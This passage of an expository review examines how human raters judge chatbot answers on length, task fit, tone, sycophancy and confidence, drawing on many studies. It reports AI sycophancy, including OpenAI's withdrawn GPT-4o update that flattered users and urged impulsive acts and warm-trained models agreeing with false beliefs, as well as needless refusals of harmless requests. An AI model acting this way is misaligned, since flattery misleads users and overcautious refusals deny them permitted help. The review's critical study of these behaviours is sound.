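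Voters may have given credit for work they could watch. But text that appears at a readable pace may also be easier to follow than a block that appears all at once, and we can't tell from the votes which explanation is right. Waiting alone had no noticeable effect. Among answers that appeared gradually, the data rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points from doubling the wait. However, *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants found answers more thoughtful after a wait of 9 to 20 seconds than after 2 seconds. The compar:IA result is the better guide to actual votes. It suggests that the slow models on SEAL Showdown won for some reason other than the wait, perhaps because their answers were better in ways the formula did not capture.

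Several studies show that people skim. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tracked the gaze of people comparing two answers and found that they paid most attention to the early part of each. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a small study of health chats, participants more often reported scanning the longer answers for relevant information, but they tended to say they valued the length. *compar:IA* (2026), the paper on the French site, warns that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting.

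An experiment on confidence gives stronger evidence than skimming does that people use length as a cue. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wu and Aji's crowdworkers, who preferred long answers with major errors to short correct ones, may also have taken length as a sign of accuracy.

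Long answers probably win with careful raters mainly because of their content, while casual raters are more swayed by length itself. A developer can check this on its own data by padding some answers, showing the same pairs to hurried and careful raters, and comparing the results. It can use the padding method from *ConCISE* (2025), in which GPT-4o was told to add filler and repetition to answers while keeping every fact and adding no new ones. Three annotators then judged only the answers' conciseness, so the study doesn't show which version they would have preferred overall.

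### Costs that a vote can miss

A pairwise vote records which answer was better, but not whether either was worth the time it took to read. If both answers are twice as long as they should be, the extra length doesn't count against either. Chen and colleagues found that votes also missed an effect of waiting. In about 324,000 conversations on the French site, doubling the wait for the first exchange lowered the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points, but slower answers did no better or worse in the votes. Replies from everyday use of ChatGPT showed the same pattern. Reading a long answer is different from waiting for a slow one, but both take up the user's time, and users who give up don't vote.

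Longer replies can also hinder understanding. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that students showed less understanding and more renewed confusion after longer replies from an AI tutor. Concrete explanations were associated with better understanding, even after accounting for length. Harder questions may have drawn longer replies, so length may not have caused the confusion. But *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) describes an experiment by other researchers in which longer dialogues and more information increased mental effort and made people more inclined to stop using the assistant.

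Very short answers can be a problem too. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to check GPT-5's answers to reasoning questions. The professionals correctly rejected an estimated 54 per cent of wrong answers of medium length, 25 per cent of short ones and 31 per cent of long ones. Only seven of the fifteen answers were wrong, two or three at each length, and some errors may have been easier to spot. The longest answer had only 150 words, so the study provides little evidence about the long answers that chatbots often write.

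### Wording a penalty for verbosity

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets have separate ratings for verbosity and quality. Under the *HelpSteer* (2023) guidelines, annotators rated verbosity on its own five-point scale, alongside helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity. *HelpSteer2* (2024) defined each level, from 0 for the most concise answer possible to 4 for a particularly long or detailed one.

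*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same 1-to-5 scale, and its guidelines relate the rating to what the user asked. For a yes-or-no question, "Yes" is succinct, while an answer that says yes, restates the question and explains the reasons is verbose. Two answers of the same length can therefore get different ratings if the prompts differ, and a wrong answer can still be succinct.

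An answer can earn a 5 on this scale through either repetition or rich detail, so a high rating is not in itself a criticism. Under the guidelines, verbosity should normally have no direct effect on how annotators rank two answers. Irrelevant or repeated material lowers the rating for clarity, and missing information lowers the rating for correctness, so the padded rice answer would lose marks for clarity and the terse one for correctness. Annotators should slightly prefer the shorter answer only if the two are otherwise tied.

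Annotators still often thought about length. About 31 per cent of their written justifications contained a word related to it, rising to 38 per cent for programming tasks. The count includes both "concise" and "thorough", so it doesn't show whether annotators more often praised brevity or detail.

A blunter rule, such as "prefer shorter answers", can lead raters to reward answers that omit important information. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested what models leave out when they are told that a user likes short answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cut its median answer from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical items it included fell from 88 to 70 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Pro cut its median from 530 words to 152, and its share fell from 96 to 89 per cent. Both models cut optional items more heavily than critical ones, and DeepSeek's relatively small loss of critical items suggests that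 much of its original text was dispensable.

The same thing can happen inside a reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two ways of making reward models less sensitive to length, one of which balances the lengths of the answers in the training data. Both made the models less accurate overall at predicting preferences, and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators had favoured the longer answer.

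Instructions can reduce this risk by asking raters to look first for anything important that is missing, then mark the sentences they would delete, and lower the rating for length only if they have marked some.

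## Judging task fit

To judge task fit, a rater has to work out what the user wanted and then decide how well the answer provides it. The user's request determines whether a sentence is padding and whether a joke, a warning or a page of code belongs in the answer. In most prompts, users don't say who they are or why they're asking, so the rater usually has to guess part of the request.

### Reconstructing the request

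A request has explicit constraints, a purpose, a user with some level of knowledge, and a form the result must take. One visitor to Chatbot Arena wanted an itinerary for a Saturday in Paris from noon to 10 p.m., with lunch and dinner, preferably vegan, and "no museums or other things that take too long". The hours, the meals and the ban on museums are explicit constraints. The purpose is probably to see a lot of the city in that time. The visitor may not know Paris well, so unfamiliar places need a short description. The natural form is a timetable that is easy to check while walking.

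*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) includes the two answers the visitor compared. The visitor chose the first, which was 102 words long and followed the request except that it included an Italian restaurant not known for vegan food. The second was 346 words long, scheduled a museum in the late afternoon, planned two dinners and stopped mid-sentence.

Many prompts give raters little information about what the user needs. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, had GPT-4o classify 3,580 prompts from five collections used to test models. It labelled 76 per cent as open-ended, 19 per cent as subjective and 18 per cent as lacking essential information, as in "What is the best team in the league?" The researchers also list details that prompts tend to leave out, about either the answer (such as its focus, level of detail or intended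 audience) or the user (such as expertise, location or age). Raters can use such a list to check which missing details would change the answer. For "Is coffee good for you?", whether the user has high blood pressure matters, but the user's occupation probably doesn't.

Raters often fill these gaps differently. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined pairs of answers on which annotators disagreed, which made up 39 per cent of one dataset and 24 per cent of another. In samples they coded by hand, about a fifth of the disagreements involved two valid readings of the prompt, and a tenth involved the level of expertise the answer assumed. For the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a database program), one answer described itself as robust and scalable, while the other displayed a command line and waited for input.

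### Partial answers and ignored constraints

A rater can list the constraints and mark each one as met, partly met or missed. Li and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo score each constraint from 0 to 3 and took the average, which gives 3.0 for the first Paris itinerary and 2.2 for the second. But an average weights all constraints equally. If the visitor were allergic to dairy, one unsafe restaurant could make the whole plan unusable, so the rater should first decide which constraints the user can't do without. The rater can check some constraints by counting, such as a word limit, but others need judgment, such as whether a river cruise takes "too long".

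Partial answers deserve credit for the parts the user can use as they are. Half a translated letter saves the user some work, but half a program may not run at all.

### What Arena voters favoured in different tasks

Li and colleagues studied which properties of an answer won votes, and whether those properties differed by task. They took 5,240 single-turn conversations from a public collection of Chatbot Arena votes, leaving out ties. The conversations fell into ten scenarios, such as code, advice and creative writing, plus a separate group of unsafe requests. GPT-4-Turbo labelled both answers in each conversation for 29 properties. Four of the researchers checked a sample of 50 and agreed with 93 per cent of its ratings of basic properties and 85 per cent of the errors it reported.

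For each scenario, the researchers then fitted this formula to the votes:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₂₉d₂₉)

Each d is +1 if answer A has more of a property than B, −1 if it has less, and 0 if the two are equal. Each w is the weight of that property. The sigmoid of a single weight gives the chance that an answer wins if it has more of that property and the two answers are equal on all the others, so 50 per cent means the property makes no difference. The fitted formulas predicted 78 per cent of the human votes.

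| Task | Most favoured | Least favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Novelty, rich information, length | Admitting limits, asking the user questions, no minor errors |
| Advice | Rich information, length, good formatting | Harmlessness, admitting limits, no minor errors |
| Creative writing | Novelty, no severe errors, meeting constraints | Harmlessness, asking the user questions, admitting limits |
| Small talk and value judgments | Length, friendliness, no severe errors | Politeness, correcting the user's mistakes, admitting limits |
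| Language tasks, such as translation | No severe errors, meeting constraints, relevance | Admitting limits, politeness, friendliness |

Friendliness helped in small talk but was among the least favoured properties in translation and similar tasks. Voters didn't necessarily dislike the least favoured properties, since some of them made almost no difference. Preferences can also reverse from one dataset to another, even for the same task.

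Averaged across scenarios and other things being equal, an answer with fewer severe errors had a 62.9 per cent chance of being preferred by human raters. The figure was 52.5 per cent for moderate errors and 49.0 per cent for minor ones. With GPT-4-Turbo judging the same pairs, the figure for severe errors was 76.2 per cent, and the researchers concluded that humans are less sensitive to errors. But GPT-4-Turbo had also labelled the errors, so the analysis left out any that only humans noticed. The highest figure among the other 31 models was 65.3 per cent, close to the human one.

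In the 388 conversations where the user expressed an opinion, support for that opinion was among the three properties voters favoured most. When a prompt contained a mistake or a bias, voters gave little weight to whether the answer corrected it. They clearly disliked answers in which the chatbot admitted a limit, such as having no internet access, especially in small talk and in response to unsafe requests.

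The votes date from 2023 or earlier, and newer models have replaced the ones people compared. The weights therefore reflect what early users rewarded and may not describe current votes.

### Medical advice

In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked 191 caregivers of children in the United States to rate answers about common childhood infections. Medical experts had vetted the 40 questions, and GPT-4o answered each in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic. Each caregiver rated two answers to each of three questions on eight qualities and overall satisfaction. This produced 1,146 evaluations.

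Before seeing any answers, over 80 per cent of the caregivers rated accuracy and credibility as highly important. The researchers then estimated how strongly each quality was linked to overall satisfaction. An odds ratio of 2 in the table means that one extra point for a quality doubled the odds of a higher satisfaction rating.

| Quality | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 2.53 | 1.95–3.27 |
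| Thoroughness (depth) | 2.15 | 1.69–2.73 |
| Accuracy | 1.81 | 1.38–2.36 |
| Readability and style | 1.75 | 1.43–2.13 |
| Credibility | 1.52 | 1.19–1.94 |
| Empathy and warmth | 1.48 | 1.27–1.72 |
| Clarity | 1.45 | 1.14–1.86 |
| Comprehensiveness (breadth) | 1.05 | 0.82–1.33 |

This doesn't show that caregivers cared less about accuracy than they had said. They rated how accurate an answer seemed to them, and most answers scored well, which left little variation to analyze. The intervals for usefulness and accuracy also overlap.

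In 120 of the 415 negative written comments, raters complained that an answer was too long or indirect, and in 116 they complained that it lacked detail. A long answer could still lack detail because the missing detail was often something specific, such as what to do next, when to see a doctor, or why the advice made sense. Caregivers welcomed a reminder to consult a professional when the answer dealt with doses or serious symptoms. Some found the same reminder patronising when it followed a simple fact, or took it as a sign that the chatbot had little to offer.

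### Vibe-testing and code

Many people judge a model by trying it on their own work, a practice known as vibe-testing. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all technical users. Of these, 82 per cent had vibe-tested a model, and 86 per cent had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. When asked how they judged answers, 92 per cent chose correctness, 59 per cent clarity and 41 per cent fit with their workflow. The researchers also analysed 40 public comparisons from sources such as blogs, forums and videos, and concluded that people personalise both what they ask and how they judge the result.

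They then tested whether this could change which model wins. LLM judges compared answers to standard programming problems from the viewpoint of each of four invented users, from a beginner to an advanced developer. A correct program always beat an incorrect one, and the user's other preferences decided the rest. The table shows GPT-5.1's win rate against the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on one set of 100 problems.

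| Wording of the problem | Beginner | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 91% |
| Neutral rewording | 6% | 93% |
| Rewritten to suit the user | 77% | 58% |

GPT-5.1 tended to write concise solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B explained at length, like a tutor. The long explanations suited the beginner but hindered the developer. Once the prompt reflected the beginner's needs, GPT-5.1 usually won, so its earlier losses came largely from the lack of information about the user.

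Six graduate students compared answers from two other pairs of models to check the LLM judges. They agreed with the judges 89 per cent of the time on the original problems, but agreement was low on the few rewritten problems they saw, so human raters still need to confirm the effect of rewriting.

### Refusals and clarifying questions

A refusal fits the task only if the chatbot can't or shouldn't do what the user wants. One of the prompts in Zhang and colleagues' data was a playful sum, "Three x 9 minus s3v3n". In one answer, the chatbot said the expression was impossible to evaluate, although the obvious reading gives 20. Another user wanted ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, and the chatbot refused in one of the two answers. A rater should accept a refusal like this only if they can name the harm that a full answer could do, and should otherwise treat it as a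 failure to answer. Hosking and colleagues' raters marked refusals down more heavily than any other type of error.

This may also partly explain why Arena voters dislike answers that admit a limit. Such answers often help less, and the 29 properties capture that only roughly. But admitting a limit is sometimes the best available answer. A chatbot without internet access should say so when a user asks for today's weather, even if an invented forecast would win more votes.

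A chatbot that is right to refuse can still offer something useful. Zhang and colleagues had an LLM judge compare pairs of refusals on which human annotators disagreed. Refusals that proposed a solution won 74 per cent of comparisons with refusals that didn't. Refusals that flatly said the chatbot couldn't comply won only 22 per cent of theirs.

Clarifying questions are worth asking when the request is unclear. In the 459 Arena conversations where the user's intent was unclear, clarifying it was one of the three properties voters favoured most. In code and creative writing overall, asking the user questions was among the properties they favoured least. A chatbot can also answer several readings of an unclear prompt at once. In Zhang and colleagues' study, an LLM judge gave such answers an average of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for clarifying questions.

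Whether a chatbot answers right away or asks a clarifying question first should depend on how much harm a wrong guess could do. If a user wants a short poem about autumn, the chatbot can write one, because the user can easily ask for another. If a parent asks how much medicine to give a child, the chatbot should first find out the child's weight and which product it is. In many other cases, it can answer the most likely interpretation, state its assumption and offer to adjust. Some of the caregivers in Huang and colleagues' study preferred a short first answer that they could follow up with questions. Ratings of single answers probably undervalue clarifying questions, because the rater never sees the better answer that the question would have led to.

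### Rating a stranger's prompt

Unlike a chatbot, a rater usually can't ask users what they meant. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, distinguish first-person evaluation, done by the people the answers are for, from third-person evaluation, done by outsiders working from a description of those people. They gave outsiders the profile of a survey respondent and asked which of two answers to an opinion question that person had chosen. The majority of three outsiders was right in 63.3 per cent of 300 cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is a hard test, because a profile may contain nothing relevant to the question.

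Outsiders do better with ordinary chatbot prompts. In three studies, experts judged pairs of answers that the prompts' writers had already voted on. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) covers general text conversations, *VisionArena* (2024) covers questions about images, and *BigCodeArena* (2025) covers programming. The table shows how often the experts agreed with the writers. Where it gives two figures, each is for one expert.

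| Answers compared | User and expert | Expert and expert |
|---|---|---|
| *Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B | 72.8%, 77.8% | 89.8% |
| *Chatbot Arena*, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8%, 83.1% | 79.4% |
| *VisionArena*, ties excluded | 72% | 77% |
| *BigCodeArena* | 80.4%, 86.0% | 83.2% |

In programming, experts agreed with users about as often as with each other, probably because they could run the code and see whether it worked. *Chatbot Arena* attributes most of the gap in its own data to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. Its experts were graduate students who spent three to five minutes on each pair and checked facts with a search engine. But they also had to guess what each user wanted, and the agreement rates don't show how much of the gap comes from wrong guesses.

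People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, participants who judged the same pair of answers twice preferred the same one 68 per cent of the time. An outsider who matches a user's vote 75 or 80 per cent of the time may therefore be doing close to as well as possible.

High agreement among outside raters doesn't prove that they understood the user's need. In *GAUGE* (2026), three people gave fairly consistent ratings of how satisfying 150 conversations between AI agents and simulated users were. But the agent had failed at its task in 57.5 per cent of the conversations they rated satisfying, almost the same as in the whole sample (57.3 per cent). In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a simulated user who knew the full need distinguished success from failure better than outside raters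 did.

One remedy is to give raters more context. Malaviya and colleagues had LLMs invent follow-up questions and answers that gave plausible details about the user, then collected 2,700 human ratings with and without them. When raters saw these details, their agreement rose by about 3 to 5 percentage points, though increases of this size could be due to chance. They also cited style and other surface features less often to justify their choices. But seeing the details didn't change which model they preferred overall. Without context, raters preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49 to 40 per cent. They preferred GPT-4o, by 53 to 33 per cent, only when the models also received the details before answering.

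Invented details can make raters more consistent, but they can't show what the real user wanted. Past ratings by the same user are more informative. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, compared LLM judges with the satisfaction scores that 90 users gave to chatbot replies in their own conversations. The best judge without personal information had a correlation of 0.21 with the users' scores. The correlation rose to 0.36, which is still weak, for a judge given the users' earlier ratings.

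Search companies face the same problem when they pay people to judge results for other people's searches. Thomas and Craswell (2023), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, collected careful feedback from real searchers and used it to choose an LLM and a prompt whose judgments matched that feedback. A rating project can similarly ask some of the prompt writers what they wanted and which answer they preferred, then check how often its outside raters agree.

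## Judging conversational tone

The right tone depends partly on the task. Li and colleagues found that friendliness helped an answer in small talk but not in translation. A joke that suits a birthday message would be out of place in a reply about chest pain. The right tone is also partly a matter of taste, and one rater may like a chatty answer that another finds tiresome. But some changes of tone change what the user learns, and raters should treat those as errors.

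### The parts of tone

"Friendly" and "annoying" are too vague to be useful judgments, because an answer can get one part of its tone right and another wrong. Suppose a user writes, "My candles cost £5 each to make. I'll sell them for £4 and make a profit once I'm selling enough. What do you think?" A good answer has to point out that the user would lose £1 on every candle.

| Part of tone | Example |
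|---|---|
| Formality | "The proposed price is below the unit cost." |
| Warmth | "Starting a business takes courage, so let's fix the price before you launch." |
| Human-likeness | "I remember how nervous I was when I opened my first shop." |
| Humour | "At that price you'd be paying people to take them away." |
| Condescension | "Anyone who can subtract will see the problem." |
| Praise | "This is a brilliant plan!" |
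| Agreement | "You're right, the profit will come with volume." |

Formality, warmth and humour are mostly matters of taste, because the user can learn about the loss from a stiff, kind or funny answer. Condescension usually leaves the content intact too, but a user who feels insulted may ignore good advice. Human-likeness is harmless in "I'd raise the price", but the story about the shop is false. Praise and agreement are the most likely to damage the content. The last two examples are wrong about the plan, and a user who believed them would lose money.

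A rater can check whether a difference in tone also changes the substance by restating each answer's content in plain words. If the restatements match, the answers differ only in tone. When a chatbot agrees with the user, the rater can also imagine that the user had expressed the opposite opinion. If the chatbot would probably have agreed with that too, its agreement is not evidence that the user is right. A developer can run this test by sending the chatbot both versions of the prompt.

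### Human-like tone

Chatbots often write as if they were people, with phrases such as "Happy to help!" Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, measured this tone and compared it with people's preferences. They used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to estimate how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said", and how probable it is after "It said":

human-like tone = log( [P("He said" + text) + P("She said" + text)] / P("It said" + text) )

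The measure gives "Hello!" a positive score, because people say it far more often than things do, and gives a piece of code a negative score. It covers only the first 300 characters, so an opening pleasantry can strongly affect the score of a long answer.

Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to five preference datasets, including PRISM and an early collection of Chatbot Arena votes. In all five, the preferred answers were on average slightly less human-like. The gap was widest in PRISM, at about 4 per cent. Greetings seemed to be an exception, with people preferring "Hi! How can I help you?" to "State your query", but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. The raters' age, gender, race and familiarity with chatbots made no clear difference.

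Something other than tone could explain such small gaps. The answers often came from different models, and some of the human-like ones were also worse. In one pair, the rejected answer claimed that the chatbot was 30 years old, while the preferred one explained that it was an AI. In addition, one of the five datasets, UltraFeedback, records the preferences of AI judges rather than people.

A second experiment compared two versions of the same small Llama model: the original, and one trained on 500 pairs in which people had preferred the less human-like answer. The researchers asked raters to compare the two versions' answers only on prompts where the tone clearly differed. Raters preferred the less human-like version for 40 per cent of these prompts and the original for 36 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

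The raters' comments are more informative than the totals. Some liked the original model for being friendly and engaging, while others found it "too friendly" or preferred answers that were "less wordy". One disliked chatbots that are "patronizing" and pretend to care. These complaints concern different faults, and raters can mark them separately, with an empty pleasantry counted as padding and an invented personal history as a factual error. Much less of the judgment then depends on personal taste.

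### Cheerful and neutral answers on Arena

LMArena found that voters favoured cheerful answers. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April 2025, added the number of emojis and five categories of tone to the regression that adjusts LMArena's ranking for length and formatting. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the chatbots' replies into the categories, from "very negative" to "very positive". A positive coefficient in the table means that the feature was associated with more wins than the models' scores would predict.

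| Feature | All features | Tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headings | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | – |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

Length had by far the largest coefficient. Voters favoured a positive tone, but emojis made almost no difference. The coefficients for the two positive tones shrank by about a third to nearly a half when the regression included length and formatting, so the apparent preference for cheerfulness was probably partly a preference for longer and better-formatted answers.

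The adjustment lowered the ranks of xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the rank of Anthropic's Claude 3.7. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which introduces software for measuring the personality of models, mentions concerns that the Maverick version was too wordy and used too many emojis.

Without any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64 per cent of comparisons and negative ones in 78 per cent. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones in 65 per cent. Arena suspects that this comes from prompts such as "Roast me", where the user wants insults.

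The tone labels also partly reflect content. As an example of a very negative tone, LMArena gives a reply to a user who asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The reply correctly says that this never happened, but rudely calls the question nonsense. Part of the penalty for a negative tone may therefore be a penalty for contradicting the user. In the example of a merely negative tone, the chatbot tells the user that there was no need to mention that Sally is a girl, then wrongly concludes that she has seven sisters instead of one. Voters had good reason to reject that answer regardless of its tone.

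The Arena result is hard to reconcile with the preference for less human-like answers. An answer can be cheerful without sounding like a particular person, which may explain some of the difference. But Cheng and colleagues also found that preferred answers scored lower on a related measure of warmth. They used Arena votes from 2023, when the competing models were much weaker, and their measure ignored most of a long answer. The two studies don't support a general rule that raters like or dislike friendly chatbots.

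### Sycophancy

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic when it flatters users or agrees with them when they are wrong. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides the behaviour into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (being too eager to please) and excitement. In one of its experiments, people talked to chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy. They rated the sycophantic ones far higher for uncritical agreement and obsequiousness, but only moderately higher for excitement. Raters therefore cannot judge sycophancy by excitement alone, since a chatbot can also endorse a bad plan calmly.

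Raters can reward sycophancy because they are often the people being flattered. The early Arena voters in Li and colleagues' analysis favoured answers that supported their own opinions. A contractor judging a response to a stranger's prompt has no opinion of their own at stake, unless they share the user's view.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, and began withdrawing the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

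OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users' feedback can also favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

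Before release, the updated model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

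OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. The update combined changes to feedback, memory and training data, among others, so the account doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The user trial is stronger evidence about ratings, because people who tried a sycophantic model approved of it on the whole. The testers had noticed a problem that didn't show up in the users' votes, but they had no precise name for it. A form with separate entries for praise and agreement might have helped them identify it.

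OpenAI promised to block future releases over problems with behaviour or personality, even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which a thumbs-up on a single reply can't measure.

### Accuracy after training for warmth

Training a chatbot to sound warmer can make it less accurate, even if the training doesn't use users' approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate warmer versions of real chatbot answers. The rewritten answers were supposed to keep the original content but add empathy, informal wording and validating language. The training set contained 3,667 pairs of messages, according to the paper's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

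The researchers then gave the original and warm models the same questions on medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models got between 4 and 35 per cent of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, with the largest increase on medical questions (8.6 points) and the smallest on trivia (4.9 points). The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above this average.

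The gap between warm and original models grew when users revealed something about themselves. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm model sympathizes and agrees.

Further tests ruled out several other explanations. All but the smallest of the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable. Their answers were shorter, but the average effect fell only to 7 points after allowing for length. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same answers. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so extra training alone did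 not cause the damage.

It is less clear from the experiment which part of warmth caused the errors. The rewritten answers included validating language, so the models may have learned from them to agree with people. A chatbot trained to be sympathetic without validating what users believe might make fewer mistakes. The models are also old, and the size of the effect may be different in current ones. Even so, developers can't assume that changing a chatbot's tone won't change the content of its answers.

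### How users rate flattering answers

People often rate flattering answers higher, but more flattery doesn't always raise the rating. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9 per cent higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, both when they read about a hypothetical situation and when they talked to a chatbot live. They also trusted the sycophantic model's ability and integrity more.

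*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared five levels of validation in answers about conflicts at work and in private life. Participants' ratings improved as the answers went from critical to neutral or affirmative, then fell when the answers became sycophantic. In most conditions, participants did not find the most flattering answers warmer. They also recognised the sycophancy, rating answers as more sycophantic as the level of validation rose.

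*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* points the same way.

The 2026 study compared a chatbot's normal behaviour with an objective persona, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. Participants felt least respected by the objective persona. The normal version scored higher on average for satisfaction and trust than any of the personas, including the sycophantic ones. Current chatbots may already be agreeable enough that extra flattery adds nothing. These experiments suggest that people dislike coldness and criticism more reliably than they enjoy heavy praise.

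The wording of the question also matters. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one received 54.6 per cent of the choices, compared with a third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging chatbot more often said its advice was the most objective. A project that asks only which chatbot people would rather talk to will therefore miss the distinction raters make between feeling understood and getting useful or objective advice.

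### When warmth is part of the task

The best argument for rewarding warmth is that people return to a chatbot that is easy to talk to, and good advice can't help someone who has left the conversation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed users' discussions about ChatGPT. Some people said its validation had helped their mental health, and many used it as an accessible form of therapy. Others complained that its praise had become meaningless because it would validate any position. Some lost their motivation when they realised that their confidence had been based on flattery.

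In an emotional conversation, warmth is part of task fit. A numbered list of coping strategies is a poor answer to a grieving user, even if every item is correct. Warmth was also associated with higher satisfaction among the caregivers in Huang and colleagues' study, though less strongly than usefulness was.

But the warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment had their largest increase in errors when users were sad, so raters should check facts most carefully in conversations where users most welcome warmth. A reply can be both warm and accurate. The original model's reply about the flat Earth was correct but ignored the user's low mood. A better answer would acknowledge the mood, explain that the Earth is round, and perhaps ask what has been going on.

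Current models seem to be better at offering support than at avoiding harmful behaviour. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations, which an LLM judge scored for helpful and harmful behaviour. Emotional support was a common strength. Across all the areas tested, many of which have little to do with tone, the models behaved as desired in 68.7 per cent of the relevant evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1 per cent. They also differed from one another much more in avoiding harm than in being helpful. When two current chatbots both sound kind, a rater will probably learn more by checking what each one agreed to than by deciding which was kinder.

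## Judging confidence

A chatbot can name the capital of Mauritania by writing "It's Nouakchott", "I'm certain it's Nouakchott" or "I think it's Nouakchott, but I'm not sure". All three answers are correct, but they express different levels of confidence, which can affect whether the user checks them. Users may act on a wrong answer that sounds certain or waste time confirming a right one that sounds doubtful. Raters therefore have to judge how sure an answer sounds as well as whether it is right.

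### Calibration

Calibration is the match between how confident answers sound and how often they are right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare it to weather forecasting. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, for example, it rains about 70 per cent of the time. To check a chatbot the same way, a researcher groups its answers by stated confidence and counts how many in each group are right.

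| Stated confidence | Answers | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70% | 20 points too confident |
| 60% | 100 | 60% | None |
| 30% | 100 | 35% | 5 points too cautious |

Expected calibration error, the usual summary figure, is the average size of the gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Here it is (20 + 0 + 5) / 3, or about 8 percentage points. It ignores the direction of the gap, so an overconfident chatbot and an overcautious one can have the same error.

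Good calibration doesn't make a chatbot useful. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a chatbot that gets every question wrong and states 0 per cent confidence each time has no calibration error. If it got every question right with the same stated confidence, its calibration error would be the largest possible.

Most answers don't include a percentage for confidence, so researchers often group them by wording. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of what models should do when their own knowledge conflicts with a document, reports how often two models answered correctly from their own knowledge.

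| Wording | Qwen model | Llama model |
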